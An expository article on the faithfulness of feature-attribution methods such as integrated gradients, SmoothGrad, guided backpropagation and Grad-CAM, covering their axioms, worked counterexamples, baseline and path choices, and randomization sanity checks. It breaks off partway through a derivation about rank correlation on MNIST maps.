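# The faithfulness of attribution methods: do integrated gradients and similar explanations reflect what a model uses?

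## What is an attribution, and what would make it faithful?

An attribution is a list of scores that explains one output of a machine-learning model. Each score represents how much one part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table, contributed to that output. Many of the standard methods date from 2013 to 2017 and were developed mainly for image classifiers, where researchers usually draw the scores as a picture with one value per pixel, called a saliency map. A doctor might want such a map to see which part of a scan led a model to its diagnosis, or a developer might want to find out whether a classifier recognises boats or only the water under them.

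Both need the scores to be faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model computes. Faithfulness is hard to check because a large network has millions of weights and there are no known correct scores to compare against. It is also hard to define because "what the model uses" has several meanings, which can lead to different answers for the same model and input.

### From slopes to scores

In attribution, a model is a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), called features, and returns a single number. For a classifier of photographs, the features are pixel values and the output is the score for one class, such as "gazelle". A classifier with a thousand classes has a thousand scores, and each attribution explains one of them.

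The gradient of f is the list of its slopes, one per feature. The slope ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes when xᵢ changes slightly and every other feature stays fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes slopes for training, finds all of them in one backward pass through the network, so gradients take little compute.

A linear model shows why slopes may not be enough. The model f(x) = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ gives a score of 8 at the input (1, 10). The slopes are 3 and 0.5, so x₁ ranks first by sensitivity to a small change. But x₁ contributes only 3 of the 8 points and x₂ contributes the other 5, so x₂ ranks first by share of the total, and both rankings are correct.

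Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the size of the slopes directly:

Mᵢ(x) = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

This is the gradient map, which for a colour image keeps the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. The reasoning was that a network, though far from linear overall, is roughly linear close to any given image, so its slopes there act like the weights of a linear model. A small change to a bright pixel moves the score a lot.

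Gradient times input goes after shares of the total instead:

xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

In the linear example it gives 3 and 5. It also has a drawback, which *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) illustrates with a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, the ball's pixels get a score of 0 even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly.

Both methods break down where the function is flat. Many networks contain rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, built the smallest possible example from one of them:

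f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

This function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient map gives the feature a score of 0, and gradient times input gives 2 × 0 = 0. Yet x is the only feature, and setting it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. This problem is called saturation, and it can occur without a perfectly flat stretch. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1.

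Integrated gradients (IG), the method Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with saturation by collecting slopes along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

x′ is the baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. As α runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope along that line, and the factor in front is how far the feature moves. In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations.

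For the ReLU example with baseline 0 and input 2, the point on the line is 2α. The slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, which averages to ½. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives an IG score of 1, exactly the change from f(0) = 0 to f(2) = 1. IG scores always add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input. This is the completeness axiom, one of the properties that led Sundararajan and colleagues to the method. The black ball is still a problem with a black baseline, because its pixels equal the baseline's, so the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is 0 and so are their scores.

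SmoothGrad addresses a different complaint, which is that gradient maps look like static. Smilkov and colleagues took an image, moved it by an amount too small for a person to notice, and found that the slopes at a single pixel swung widely over that short distance. Their remedy was to average the map over N copies of the input, each with fresh random noise gₖ:

SGᵢ(x) = (1/N) × Σₖ ∂f(x + gₖ)/∂xᵢ

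Using more than about 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. If the gradients keep their signs, their average estimates the gradient of a blurred version of f, as Sarpong and Commey point out. So SmoothGrad describes a slightly different function from the one the model computes, and whether that matters depends on what the map is for.

Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, changes the backward pass itself. In ordinary backpropagation a ReLU with input z lets the slope signal R through if z was positive on the forward pass. Guided backpropagation adds a condition:

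signal passed down = R if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

Guided backpropagation is meant to keep only the evidence that pushes the chosen unit up, and it produces much cleaner pictures. But the result is no longer the gradient of any particular function, and Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that it isn't a true gradient. For example, let f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is 0 for every x. At a positive x, the true slope is 1 − 1 = 0, but guided backpropagation discards the negative branch and returns 1.

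Grad-CAM works from the last convolutional layer of an image network, which still has a spatial layout. Its activations form a stack of small grids, or feature maps, and each grid Aᵏ records where in the image one learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, gave each grid a weight, the average slope of the class score over its Z positions, and added the grids up:

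wₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

The map is bright where the image contains patterns that raise the class score, and the outer ReLU removes regions that lower that score. The map is also coarse. For VGG, a standard classifier of the time, it has 14 × 14 cells, which software stretches to cover the photograph.

SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation are two other common families. SHAP switches features one at a time from their reference values to their actual values, and gives each feature the change in output when it switches, averaged over the possible orders. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and redistributes it backward layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed into it. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) describes this method alongside the gradient methods.

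### Faithful or merely plausible

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) compares the output of several of these methods with that of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions between light and dark without using a classifier or training data. The edge detector's pictures looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, and the marked edges fell on the parts of the object that a person would expect to matter. A person could easily have accepted such a picture as an explanation of the classifier's decision.

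The edge picture is plausible, meaning it looks right to a person, but it cannot be faithful to a classifier that had no part in making it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers routinely confuse the two properties, and that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because people who knew how the model reached its output wouldn't need the explanation.

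In an early evaluation, Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and preferred the maps whose highlights stayed on the object and off the background. They said they judged the maps this way because they had no ground truth to measure against. They also acknowledged that the noise in a gradient map might be accurate, with scattered pixels really driving the model's decision. In that case, smoothing would make the map more plausible but less faithful.

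Scoring maps against hand-drawn boxes produces numbers but has the same weakness. Selvaraju and colleagues turned their maps into boxes around the object and missed the target in 56.5% of cases, against 61.1% for gradient maps on the same network. That is useful for finding objects, but if a model recognises boats by the water, a faithful map will highlight the water and score badly. Sundararajan and colleagues found that their IG map for a photograph of a cabbage butterfly also highlighted pixels on the leaf, and they thought the context might be contributing to the prediction.

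Testing whether an explanation helps people make better decisions also doesn't show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights contain no information about how the model reached its answer.

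They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model and loses information, so someone can always find an input where it doesn't match the model. They propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. That seems right, but measuring degrees of faithfulness requires a scale, and the field has not agreed on one. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

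### Four meanings of "uses"

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of the word "uses". A model might count as using a feature if the feature accounts for part of the difference between this output and the output at a baseline, if removing the feature would change the output, or if changing it slightly would. Sometimes the question is instead which units inside the network perform the computation.

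Small functions are enough to show how the meanings that concern inputs differ. In the table, the baseline is zero, and removing a feature means setting it to zero. The product x₁ × x₂ needs both features. The function in the last column extends the earlier ReLU example to two features, either of which is enough by itself.

| | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 | x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1) | 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1) |
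|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the difference from the baseline (IG) | 1 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Fall in output when one feature is removed | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Effect of a nudge (slope) | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

IG gives the same scores to a model that needs both features and to a model that needs only either one. Using those scores to predict the effect of removing a feature would give the wrong answer for both models. The scores are still a correct way to split a total of 1 between two features with identical roles. They also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show this with the product, where moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the scores from ½ and ½ to 0 and 1, because only x₂ then differs from the baseline.

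Internal units are a separate matter, because different units can compute the same function. The one-feature example 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals x − ReLU(x − 1) for every x. At x = 2, the ReLU in the first expression outputs 0, so forcing it to 0 changes nothing. The ReLU in the second outputs 1, and forcing it to 0 raises the expression's value from 1 to 2. IG on the input is 1 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many faithfulness tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. These two expressions are a simple counterexample, at least if "reasoning" covers what the units do.

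Each meaning has its own test. If the scores are meant to describe the effect of small changes, a researcher changes the input slightly and compares the actual change in output with the change that the scores predict. If they are meant to describe the effect of removing features, the researcher deletes the highest-ranked features and measures how the output changes. However, a photograph with parts deleted is unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output may fall for that reason alone. The equivalent of removal for internal units is ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with zero, an average or its value on another input.

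Shares of a difference are harder to test. Adding up the scores checks only their total, not how it is split among the features, and IG passes this check by construction. A stronger check uses a model whose important features are already known, for instance because the researcher planted a shortcut in the training data and confirmed that the model had learned it. Under any of these meanings, an explanation should at least change when someone replaces the model's weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation's explanations barely change.

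The methods answer different questions, so they unsurprisingly disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that such disagreement is evidence about the model only when the methods share a baseline, a path and a notion of removal. That is fair to IG and the gradient map, which measure different things, but it doesn't justify every odd score. When guided backpropagation returns 1 for the input of a function that is always 0, the score is wrong whether it is read as a share of the difference, the effect of removing the input or the effect of changing it slightly.

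## What do the axioms behind integrated gradients guarantee?

Guided backpropagation fails on a function small enough to check by hand. With a real network, it is much harder to tell whether the method is at fault for a strange attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the obvious experiment of scrambling the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the class score drops. But the score might drop sharply just because the altered image is unusual, and highlights on the background might be the fault of either the network or the method. They could not think of an experiment that separated errors caused by the model, the altered data and the attribution method. So they wrote down properties that any reasonable method should have, which they called axioms, and looked for a method that had them.

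### The six axioms

Several of the axioms come from the economics of cost sharing, which studies how to divide the cost of a joint project among its users. Economists in that field have known the IG formula since 1974 as the Aumann–Shapley method.

- Sensitivity (a): if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score.
- Sensitivity (b): a feature that the function doesn't depend on at all gets a score of zero.
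- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores.
- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Linearity: the scores for a × f₁ + b × f₂ are a times the scores for f₁ plus b times the scores for f₂.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

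The gradient map breaks sensitivity (a), because it gives zero to the only feature of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. Implementation invariance is easier to break than it looks. DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a baseline backward through the network unit by unit, does so on this pair from Sundararajan and colleagues:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

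The functions f and g are equal everywhere, and both give 1 at (3, 1). With a zero baseline, IG scores the features 1.5 and −0.5 for both functions. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g, only because g subtracts the 1 in a different place.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let h(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at a point on the line from baseline to input. By the chain rule, its slope is

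h′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

where the slopes on the right are those at that point. Integrating the right side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the IG scores. Integrating the left side gives h(1) − h(0), which is f(x) − f(x′).

The 2017 paper stated the conditions for the fundamental theorem too loosely, requiring only that f be continuous and have a slope almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, give Cantor's staircase as a counterexample. This continuous function climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so IG would give it a total of 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness under stricter conditions, where the steepness of f is bounded and f has a slope at almost every point on the line from the baseline to the input.

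Ordinary ReLU networks satisfy these conditions for most inputs but not all. For example, the function max(x₁, x₂) has no gradient at any point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Software still returns scores, usually by taking the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0. A program that computes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ then gives scores of 0 and 1, while one that computes it as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gives 1 and 0. These scores violate both implementation invariance and symmetry, but this happens only when the whole line runs along a kink.

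### The uniqueness claims and their repairs

Many methods satisfy most of these axioms. A path method works like IG but can follow any route from baseline to input, adding up slope times movement for each feature. In Lerma and Lucas's example, the product x₁ × x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the score of x₁ is the area under the route and the score of x₂ is the area above it. The straight line used by IG gives each feature ½. A route that moves x₁ first and then x₂ gives them 0 and 1. The two areas always add up to 1, the change in the product, so every route satisfies completeness.

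Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG by claiming that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness, and that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Both claims need an extra assumption.

The claim about path methods relied on Eric Friedman's theorem about cost sharing. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, noticed that the theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand grows and that nobody pays a negative share. Neither assumption holds for networks, because a network's output can fall as a feature grows, and attributions then have to allow negative scores. Once negative scores are allowed, methods whose paths double back also satisfy the axioms.

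A route that goes once anticlockwise around the edge of the square before following the diagonal gives x₁ a score of −½ and x₂ a score of 1½ for the product. The total is right, and the method satisfies all four axioms, but a negative score for x₁ is absurd because raising x₁ never lowers the output.

The missing axiom is non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values to their input values. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that any method satisfying completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and non-decreasing positivity is either a path method in which each feature moves in only one direction or an average of such methods.

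Because the axioms allow an average over routes, they also allow a rival to integrated gradients, the Shapley value. This rule, which underlies SHAP, averages over all the routes that change one feature at a time.

The symmetry claim fails because the axiom covers only pairs of features that start equal and end equal. For any other pair, the route can bend. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give this example, where t runs from 0 to 1:

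γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

Lerma and Lucas's method follows a bent path from the baseline to the input. Two features that start at the same value and change by the same amount stay equal along this path, so the method preserves symmetry. But for the product of two features at (1, ½) with a zero baseline, it attributes 0.4 to the first and 0.1 to the second, whereas IG attributes ¼ to each. Lerma and Lucas admitted that their path was artificial and saw no reason to prefer it to a straight line. However, *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), a practical method whose path adapts to the model to reduce noise, also preserves symmetry.

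Lundstrom and Razaviyayn fix this by also requiring affine scale invariance: if a feature is converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius and the model is adjusted to match, the scores must stay the same. The bent route fails this test. If the second feature is measured in units half as large, its value becomes 1, the route becomes straight, and the scores change from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.25 and 0.25. Among methods that follow a single route without doubling back, only IG satisfies both symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance.

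They also single out IG with other sets of axioms. One set specifies how to divide credit for a product of powers among the features. For x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂ at (2, 2) with a zero baseline, IG gives x₁ a share of 100/101, because x₁ enters the multiplication 100 times. The Shapley value gives each feature half, a split they call naive. Another set requires each score to be proportional to the feature's value when the output depends only on the sum of the features. They concede that this requirement makes more sense for investors sharing a return than for the inputs of a model, and they doubt that any single attribution method is best. The theorems now look sound, but they favor IG only for a user who already wants the extra axiom.

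### Two complete answers

Sundararajan and colleagues gave an example where the choice matters. Let f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), so there is an output change of 1 to divide between the two inputs.

The straight line consists of the points (α, 3α). The smaller value is always x₁, so the slopes are 1 and 0 along the whole line, and IG gives (1, 0). The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the inputs can change. If x₁ changes first, the output stays at min(1, 0) = 0 until x₂ changes, so x₂ gets the full credit of 1. If x₂ changes first, x₁ gets the full credit. The average is (½, ½).

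Both answers satisfy completeness, and symmetry preservation doesn't apply because 1 and 3 differ. Sundararajan and colleagues thought that preferring one answer was somewhat subjective. IG identifies x₁ as the bottleneck, since raising x₂ wouldn't change the output. But setting x₂ to its baseline would lower the output from 1 to 0, so IG's score of 0 for x₂ is a badly wrong prediction of the effect of removing it. Sensitivity (a) doesn't prevent this because it applies only when the input and baseline differ in one feature, and here they differ in two.

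The IG scores are also unstable here. They are 1 and 0 at (1, 1.01), but 0 and 1 at (1.01, 1). Lundstrom and colleagues proved more generally that IG can be hypersensitive to the input when a network contains ReLUs or max functions.

Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the Shapley value requires too much computation, since an image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be added in an enormous number of orders. They also suspected that the method would produce artefacts, because it runs the model on mixtures of the image and the baseline that are unlike anything in the training data.

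### The choice of baseline

The uniqueness theorems hold for any baseline, so they don't help in choosing one. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline that has a near-zero score and contains no signal. A low score isn't enough by itself, because a slightly altered photograph of a microscope can score zero for "elephant", but attributions measured from it would partly reflect the microscope.

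A black image seems to meet both conditions, but using it as the baseline gives black pixels a score of zero, as in the example of the black ball. Choosing a different path doesn't solve this if each feature can change in only one direction. A feature that starts and ends at the same value then never changes, so its score is zero under all such methods and any average of them, including the Shapley value.

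One response is to average over many baselines. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) describes expected gradients, which uses training examples as baselines, and proposes a variant that needs less computation and samples baselines along the path. The user must then choose a distribution of baselines. For the product at (1, 1), giving equal weight to the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) produces scores of ¼ and ¾, and other weights produce other scores.

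In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) review comparisons on brain scans, geoscientific data and photographs in which different baselines led to different attributions. They argue that a neutral input should lie on the decision boundary, where the classifier scores the classes equally, and they offer a method for finding one. This gives the baseline a clear meaning, but they tested the method only on synthetic data. On photographs, the search might well return an image like the doctored microscope.

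*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured the effect of the baseline using 500 ImageNet photographs and ResNet18, a standard classifier. The DiffID score in the table is the difference between the results of inserting and deleting the highest-ranked pixels, and higher is better.

| Method | Zero image | Mean colour | Blurred copy of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
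| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Changing the baseline from the zero image to a blurred copy of the input nearly doubles IG's score. Guided IG ranks first with the mean colour as the baseline but last with the blurred copy. A comparison of path methods that uses only one baseline may therefore reflect the choice of baseline more than differences between the methods.

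### Points along the path

*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that, for a fixed path, a set of axioms allows only one formula for the scores. Which path to use remains an open question. Paths other than the straight line also satisfy completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance, which allows methods such as the one in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) to replace it.

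The main objection to the straight-line path is that it can pass through off-distribution inputs. The midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a dim photograph, which a network may handle well enough, but intermediate inputs can cause more trouble with other kinds of data. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that the average state of a physical system may never occur, and that even a line between two real states can cross physically meaningless ones, where the model's gradients may be unrealistic. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes that two runs of a bank's stress-test forecast may contain different loans or even use different model code, so there may be no valid state between them.

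Suppose that two features are yes-or-no answers, coded as 1 and 0. The models x₁ × x₂ and x₁² × x₂ then agree on every valid input, but at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, IG gives (½, ½) for the first and (⅔, ⅓) for the second. The difference comes entirely from inputs such as (0.5, 0.5), which never occur. Implementation invariance doesn't rule this out, because the models differ at those inputs. The Shapley value gives (½, ½) for both models, since it only uses the corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). But if the two answers always agree in the data, (1, 0) and (0, 1) never occur, so the Shapley value also uses inputs that the data never contain.

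### Too few steps

Approximating the integral with a finite number of steps introduces error. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended checking that the scores add up to approximately f(x) − f(x′), and using more steps if they don't. They usually needed 20 to 300 steps to bring the total within 5%, but they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

Recent work often uses more steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings from 100 to 1,500 steps on language models. About 500 were enough for Falcon, Llama and Mistral, but Qwen converged more slowly, so the paper used 1,000 for it. The number of steps needed also varies between inputs to the same model. *Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026) applied IG to two models that predict properties of porous crystals. With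 256 steps, the sum of the attributions was within 5% of the correct value for 96.4% of the crystals under one model and 98.2% under the other. With 512 steps, the figures were 99.2% and 99.5%.

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in the model's output equals the numerical error of the summed integral. But errors in individual scores can cancel in the sum. Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² − x₂², with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The true IG scores are 1 and −1, but a single-step approximation that uses the slopes at the input gives 2 and −2. Both pairs add up to 0, which matches the change in output, so the check passes even though each computed score is twice its true size.

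*Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling* (2026) uses a better check. It doubles the number of points, compares the individual scores before and after, and accepts them only if their combined change is at most about 0.1% of their combined size. In the example, going from one point to two changes the scores from 2 and −2 to 1.5 and −1.5, which exposes the error.

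### Do the axioms imply faithfulness?

The axioms guarantee faithful scores when the model f is a sum of separate functions, one per feature: f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that completeness and sensitivity (b) leave only one possible score for a function of a single feature, which is its change in value from baseline to input. Linearity extends this to sums, so each feature gets fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ), where x′ is the baseline. This is how far the output would fall if the feature returned to its baseline value. IG and the Shapley value agree on such models, and their scores are faithful both as shares of the difference in output between input and baseline and as effects of removing a feature.

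The guarantee doesn't hold when features interact, as they do in nearly every deep network. The minimum example shows that the axioms don't guarantee in general that scores reflect the effect of removing a feature. The flat ReLU example shows the same for small changes to a feature, since IG gives a score of 1 where the slope is 0. An impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods also limits what we can infer from their scores about how the model responds to changed inputs.

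Taimeskhanov and Garreau think the axioms are too restrictive. They prove that any complete, linear method that satisfies sensitivity (b) equals the gradient times (input − baseline), plus a remainder. If the method is also stable under small changes to the model, the model's curvature limits the size of the remainder. They worry that such methods may share the known faults of gradient times input, including its resemblance to an edge detector.

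It is fair to worry that the axioms are too strict for a nearly linear model. But the limit they place on how much attributions can differ grows with the number of features and with the sharpest curvature anywhere in the input range. Smoothing the kinks of a ReLU network ever more tightly makes that curvature grow without bound. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value satisfy all three axioms and still differ by ½ on each feature of min(x₁, x₂). For deep networks, the axioms seem too loose.

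An accurately computed IG score is, by definition, a feature's correct share of the difference in output between the input and the baseline, but only for the chosen baseline and the straight-line path. The axioms don't make this share more faithful than the one the Shapley value gives. Implementation invariance requires networks that compute the same function to get the same scores, so the scores can't be faithful to which internal units a network uses. Conductance, which extends IG to internal units, therefore can't satisfy that axiom.

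Sensitivity (b) guarantees, for every network, that if a feature has a nonzero IG score, the output depends on that feature somewhere, though possibly only at inputs that never occur. A feature can still score zero when the output depends on it, so a zero score for an applicant's postcode doesn't prove that a lending model ignores the postcode.

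## Do the explanations change when the model's weights or labels are randomized?

A method can satisfy every axiom in the previous section and still produce a saliency map that mostly reproduces the input image. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple test of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. The test erases what the network has learned, computes the map again and compares it with the original. If the two maps are alike, the method isn't explaining anything the network learned, and a developer can't use it to find out why the network makes mistakes.

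One of their examples is a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. They computed a guided backpropagation map for one X-ray, replaced all the network's weights with random numbers, and computed the map again. The two maps looked nearly the same. A radiologist who found the first map convincing would presumably have found the second convincing too, although the randomized network had learned nothing about bones.

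Researchers now use the same comparison well beyond saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which a brain scan, analyzed with the standard statistics of the time, appeared to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions. The paper gives a similar example using BERT, a language model, with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations still predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than one might expect from a network that had learned nothing. The paper therefore recommends comparing any finding about a trained network with the result of the same analysis on a randomized one.

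### Randomizing weights and labels

Adebayo and colleagues randomized weights in two ways. In the first, cascading randomization, they replaced the weights of the top layer, which computes the class scores, with random numbers and computed the map. They then randomized the next layer down as well, computed the map again, and continued until no learned weights were left. Their main network was Inception v3, a standard classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. They randomized it in 17 steps, one block of layers at a time, including the biases and the normalization variables.

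They also ran the test on small convolutional and fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST). They drew the random weights from a narrow bell curve centered on zero, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

In a cascade, a change in the explanation at the fifth step could be due to any combination of the five blocks randomized so far. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained, to isolate each layer's effect.

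The label test compares the attribution maps of two trained networks with the same architecture. One is trained on the true labels and learns what each digit looks like. The other is trained on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, until it gets more than 95% of the training images right. Because the shuffled labels have nothing to do with the images, this second network can only memorize the labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images.

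For example, a model might be trained to diagnose patients from CT scans. If its explanations stayed the same after it was retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, they could not reflect the relationship between a scan and its diagnosis.

### Comparing two maps

The main measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by score and correlates the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Adebayo and colleagues computed it with both the raw scores and their absolute values, which drop the sign showing whether a pixel raises or lowers the class score.

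Signed and unsigned correlations can differ greatly. If randomization kept the size of every score but gave each one a random sign, the unsigned correlation would be 1 and the signed correlation would be close to 0.

They used two more measures for photographs, meant to capture whether the maps look alike. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The other summarizes the edge directions in each part of a map as a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), then correlates the two maps' histograms.

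To calibrate these measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared random noise with the gradient, gradient-times-input and IG maps of 50 photographs. The average similarity was within 0.005 of zero on every measure. A similarity of 0.4 between maps from a trained and a randomized network therefore needs an explanation other than chance.

### Results by method

The gradient map and Grad-CAM passed. In the label test, the gradient map and its SmoothGrad version changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. But whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed among the highest of all the methods, close to the scores of the methods that failed, possibly because its maps are so coarse and smooth that any two look fairly similar window by window. Sarpong and Commey also point out that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative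 for the task at hand.

Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight test because their maps stayed almost the same whichever single layer Adebayo and colleagues randomized. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel, so it takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation. In the label test, guided backpropagation's maps did change, but the map of a digit still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so it looked sensible even though the network had only memorized random labels.

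Adebayo and colleagues later corrected the original paper's claim that guided backpropagation is completely invariant to the weights, reporting that randomizing the lower layers does distort the map. Randomizing the higher layers still makes no difference, and even a completely random network produces a map that looks very much like the input. This happens because the method discards negative signals. The result may also depend on the data, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that guided backpropagation passes the randomization test on specially built tasks where an image contains several objects and only one determines the label.

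The results for IG depended on the similarity measure, and those for gradient times input were much the same. In the maps of a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird was still recognisable after Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of Inception v3. The unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and HOG all reflected this resemblance, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the researchers randomized the top layers.

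In the label test, too, many scores changed sign but the shape of the digit remained visible. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst judging by eye might well accept an IG map from the network trained on random labels as a legitimate explanation.

### The reply from two of IG's authors

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had reached a harsher conclusion about IG in an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. Using 200 images per data set, they concluded that random networks produce explanations similar to those of trained ones, both visually and by rank correlation. They conjectured that the maps mostly reflect simple features from the lower layers, which a convolutional network captures even with random weights. As evidence, they cited an experiment in which a classifier trained on the outputs of a random convolutional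 network misclassified only 2% of handwritten digits.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, defended IG against this conclusion, arguing that two choices in the analysis had produced the high correlation. They addressed only IG on MNIST and said explicitly that they were not showing IG to be trustworthy. They had developed the method with Yan, so they had a stake in defending it, but their argument is easy to check.

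One choice was to include the black pixels. Adebayo and colleagues had used a black baseline, which gives every black pixel an IG score of zero. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so these pixels tie at zero in every IG map of the image, regardless of the network.

Ties like these raise the rank correlation. Suppose an image has ten pixels, eight of them black, and two maps rank the other two in opposite orders. Once we take absolute values, the eight black pixels tie for the lowest rank in both maps, and the other two take the top two ranks. The correlation is 0.975, even though the maps disagree about the only two pixels whose ranks could differ.

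For a large image, let p be the share of pixels that are zero in both maps, and suppose that the remaining unsigned scores are unrelated. The expected correlation is then

3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

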